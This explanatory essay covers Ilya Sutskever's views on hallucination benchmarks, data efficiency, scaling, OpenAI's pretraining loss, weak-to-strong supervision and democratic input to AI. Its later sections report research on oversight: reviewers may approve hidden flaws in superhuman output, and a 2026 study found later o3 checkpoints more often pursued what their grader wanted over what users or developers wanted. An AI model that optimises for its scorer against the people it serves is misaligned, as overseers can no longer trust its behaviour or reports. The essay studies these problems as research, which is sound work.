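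Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a newer test that compares models from different companies on 6,000 difficult factual questions. All but three of the models it tested at first were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

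The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gets 20 of the remaining 40 wrong, so 20% of all its responses are wrong, not half. The table applies the same calculation to models from autumn 2026. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so there are two versions.

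| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | original | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | original | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | original | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave wrong responses half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol and was more accurate, so a model can hallucinate less without losing accuracy. Google's Argon and Carbon show more of a trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon was 5 points less accurate than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This may mean that Argon declines some questions it could have got right. Carbon, released a month later, was 10 points more accurate than Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%, according to the firm's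 *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Whether Argon's caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The firm's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and on the original version Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same, at 42 and 43. If each wrong answer instead lost three points, the penalty for a 75% threshold, Argon would score about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. The difference could matter a great deal to someone checking a drug dose but very little to someone looking for ideas to follow up.

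A low rate by itself proves little. In a September snapshot of Artificial Analysis's results, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined to answer most questions. The rates also depend on the choice of questions or the testing conditions. Argon's fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%.

The trend is not steadily downward either. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, 9 points above the model it replaced. These figures measure how models behave without identifying which kind of training caused the behavior, so Google's low rates are not evidence for human feedback in particular.

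The incentives have begun to change, at least at this one firm. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives 10% of the weight in the firm's main index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Under these weights, a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate would gain from an extra guess only if it were more than about 77% sure. Another 10% of the index goes to HLE-Diamond, a revised version of one of the nine right-or-wrong tests that Kalai and colleagues had criticised, and on that test there is still no penalty for a wrong guess.

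## What did he expect of data, human supervision and public control?

Sutskever saw hallucination as one of several related problems. In Coconote's transcript, he says that his research aims, which also included reliability and learning from less data, are "all connected". He later partly explains the connection by saying that if a model can learn more from less data, people can more easily teach it the skills it lacks and "convey to it our desires and preferences". HackerNoon's edited transcript omits both remarks and lists the aims without connecting them.

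The link makes sense because examples of what people want are much scarcer than text. Suppose a hospital wants its assistant to ask about allergies before it discusses a drug. The hospital will probably never teach it this if that takes ten thousand graded conversations, but a nurse could do it in an afternoon if five were enough. However, five conversations about antibiotics don't show whether the assistant should also ask before it suggests a recipe with peanuts. A new member of staff would work that out from the reason for the rule. Fast learning therefore helps only if the model also generalises from the examples much as a person would, a point Sutskever stressed far more in later years.

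### Brains and data

Smith raised the subject by repeating something he had heard from Hinton, that language models hold an enormous amount of data in a modest number of parameters, whereas the brain has trillions of connections and sees relatively little data.

Some rough numbers show the size of the difference. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, or less than one parameter per token. A person who hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in twenty years. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which is over half a million for each of those words. The comparison is a little unfair, since people also learn from what they see and touch, and a connection in the brain is not quite the same as a parameter. Even so, GPT-3 needed well over a thousand times as many words as that person.

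Smith asked whether the problem was the hardware or the training. Sutskever agreed that current methods need a lot of data, "especially early in training", but said models become less data-hungry later. This is plausible because a network that already represents grammar, people and places can use them to build new skills, much as a Spanish speaker learns Italian quickly. He wondered whether "we even care that we need all this data" to get to that point. He thought models could learn more from less data, and that this would take "some creative ideas".

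In a talk that Stanford eCorner published the following month, he said that a person needs perhaps two textbooks and 200 exercises to learn calculus, while a network needs a very large number of maths books.

### What to scale

Sutskever objected that people took "The Bitter Lesson" to mean that only scale matters. In that 2019 essay, Sutton had argued that general methods making good use of computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. "You gotta scale something specific", Sutskever told Smith, and it has to be something that improves as it grows. A recurrent network and a transformer can have the same number of parameters and be trained on the same text, but the transformer makes much better use of both. Sutskever thought researchers might one day find "some little twist" on current networks that would be even better to scale.

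This objection is fair to the slogan but less so to the essay, since Sutton was already writing about methods that benefit from computation. Sutskever seems to have noticed this, because he corrected himself from the lesson "as articulated" to the takeaway people had drawn from it.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much the recipe matters. They trained small models using combinations of publicly known model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

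Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room for plenty of mediocre material. They also think the newer designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. Sutskever made a similar point about needing something that can benefit from scale.

Sutskever judges rising costs by whether the results are worth the money, which is sensible for a company planning a training run. But Smith had asked how much society would accept, and the people who put up with a new power station may not benefit from the model.

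### From scaling back to research

Sutskever already expected the supply of text to run out. While still at OpenAI, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the data situation was "still quite good" but that developers would one day need other ways to improve their models. This was the main subject of his December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He said that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet.

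He went further in a second interview in November 2025, transcribed in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. The most fundamental problem, he said, was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100.

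One explanation for people's advantage in learning is that evolution built a lot of knowledge into the brain. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He concluded that people may have "better machine learning, period", and that their example proves a machine could learn this way too. This argument has the same form as the one behind AlexNet, and the same gap. Sutskever also conceded that neurons may do more computation than people think. He said he had ideas about the underlying principle but could not discuss them freely.

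Most of this extends what he told Smith in 2023. He had already said that it matters what people scale and that learning from less data would need new ideas. But he also asked then whether anyone should care how much data a model needs, because a trained model learns quickly. By 2025 he took the problem more seriously, because he thought that even trained models learned too narrowly.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

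A year later OpenAI published figures that allow a partial check. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models predict text that was not in their training data. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, describes training these models as building a compressor, much as Sutskever had.

The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). This is the code length from the compression argument, per token and in natural-log units, so a lower figure means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability that the model gave the right token therefore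 rose from about 40% to about 47%. If both models divide text into tokens in the same way, the newer one could store the test text in about 16% less space.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses the record of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

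The slow years fit Sutskever's account well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though released almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them to later stages of training and to reasoning models. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so OpenAI had found another kind of training to scale.

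The fast stretch is more awkward for him, since it began about three months after he had declared the age of scaling over. Its cause is unclear. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It could then use computing power it had been unable to use before. If so, the acceleration is partly catching up and may not last.

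The test could also mislead. OpenAI took the text from its own code, so a model trained on more code may do better without improving as much at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that the sample of text is small.

If gw is right, research revived pretraining and scale then multiplied the benefit, which is compatible with what Sutskever told Patel. But anyone who took him to mean that pretraining could bring little further improvement was wrong, at least about OpenAI. He had tried to prevent that reading by clarifying that scaling would keep bringing improvements, though "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

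### Teachers who know less than the model

In the recording, Sutskever talks about reliable and controllable models but never says "alignment", the field's usual word for getting AI to do what people intend. He said that AI tools do most of the teachers' work, but that people have to review the model's behaviour for it to become highly reliable. In the earlier interview with Patel, he imagined people doing 1% of the teaching and AI 99%, but he did not want AI to do all of it.

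This arrangement is manageable as long as the reviewers could do the task themselves. But if a model writes a program that none of them could have written, they may approve a hidden flaw, and an AI tool trained on their approvals may then approve the same flaw thousands of times. Sutskever told Patel that he would want several safeguards at once. Developers would search hard for cases where a model misbehaves and use other networks to examine how it works inside. He hoped that a small, well-understood network could ultimately check a large one.

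In December 2023 he and his colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment on supervisors who know less than the model. Nobody could yet test people supervising a superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model to supervise a large one. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

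gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students generally did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, with the largest difference in size, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels raised this to nearly 80%. This supports Sutskever's claim that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and that teaching mainly brings it out.

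The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, where ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is a serious weakness because a reward model in RLHF has to make that prediction. The researchers also noted that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. And GPT-4 had probably been trained on plenty of human writing about these tasks, whereas a superhuman model may have to do things no one has written about.

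Sutskever described a model that sees from someone's reaction that "that's not what you wanted". But a model could instead learn what earns a good score, which in training usually matches what people want. Højmark and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

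This suggests that reinforcement learning can push a model towards whatever its scorer rewards, though it doesn't show that the released o3 behaved the same way, because the run left out safety training. If AI does 99% of the scoring, any difference between the AI's standards and what people want matters more.

Sutskever had told Patel that alignment should improve faster than capability. Pachocki's 2026 post proposes a way to enforce something similar. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica reports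 that Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

### A "high bandwidth form of democracy"

Better supervision would not settle whose wishes a model should follow. Smith had heard people suggest that a large enough model could resolve a conflict to everybody's satisfaction. Sutskever thought future models might be able to work on such problems, but his own suggestion was that citizens could tell a network how they would like it to behave, and somebody would combine their answers into instructions. He called this "a high bandwidth form of democracy" because each citizen would supply much more information than a vote does. A page of explanation can convey thousands of bits, compared with at most one for a choice between two candidates.

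He also told Patel that he would find it "very unexciting" for a government to run society by following an AI's advice, and that he would rather people were free to make their own mistakes. This fits his doubt that any system could understand everything about a complicated situation.

He admitted that the idea "opens a whole lot of questions", and one of them is how to combine the answers. Three equally large groups might disagree about what a chatbot should do when a teenager asks about extreme diets. The first prefers an answer with a warning, then refusal, then a plain answer. The second prefers refusal, then a plain answer, then a warning. The third prefers a plain answer, then a warning, then refusal. Two of the three groups prefer a warning to refusal, two prefer refusal to a plain answer, and two prefer a plain answer to a warning, so whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers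 another. Asking people how strongly they feel might resolve this, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

In May 2023, two months after the interview, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic input to AI, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. One funded project came close to what Sutskever had described. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what a model should consider when it responds to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser in a given situation. About 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if the group had not judged their own value the wisest. This is encouraging, though people can agree on broad values more easily than on what a model should write.

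In August 2025 OpenAI reported the results of a larger exercise it called collective alignment. Over 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes, largely to clarify existing rules, and did not adopt others.

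Public input changed the rules a little, but this was a consultation rather than a democracy, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, and participants could not overrule it. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining also depend on companies adopting them and keeping to them.
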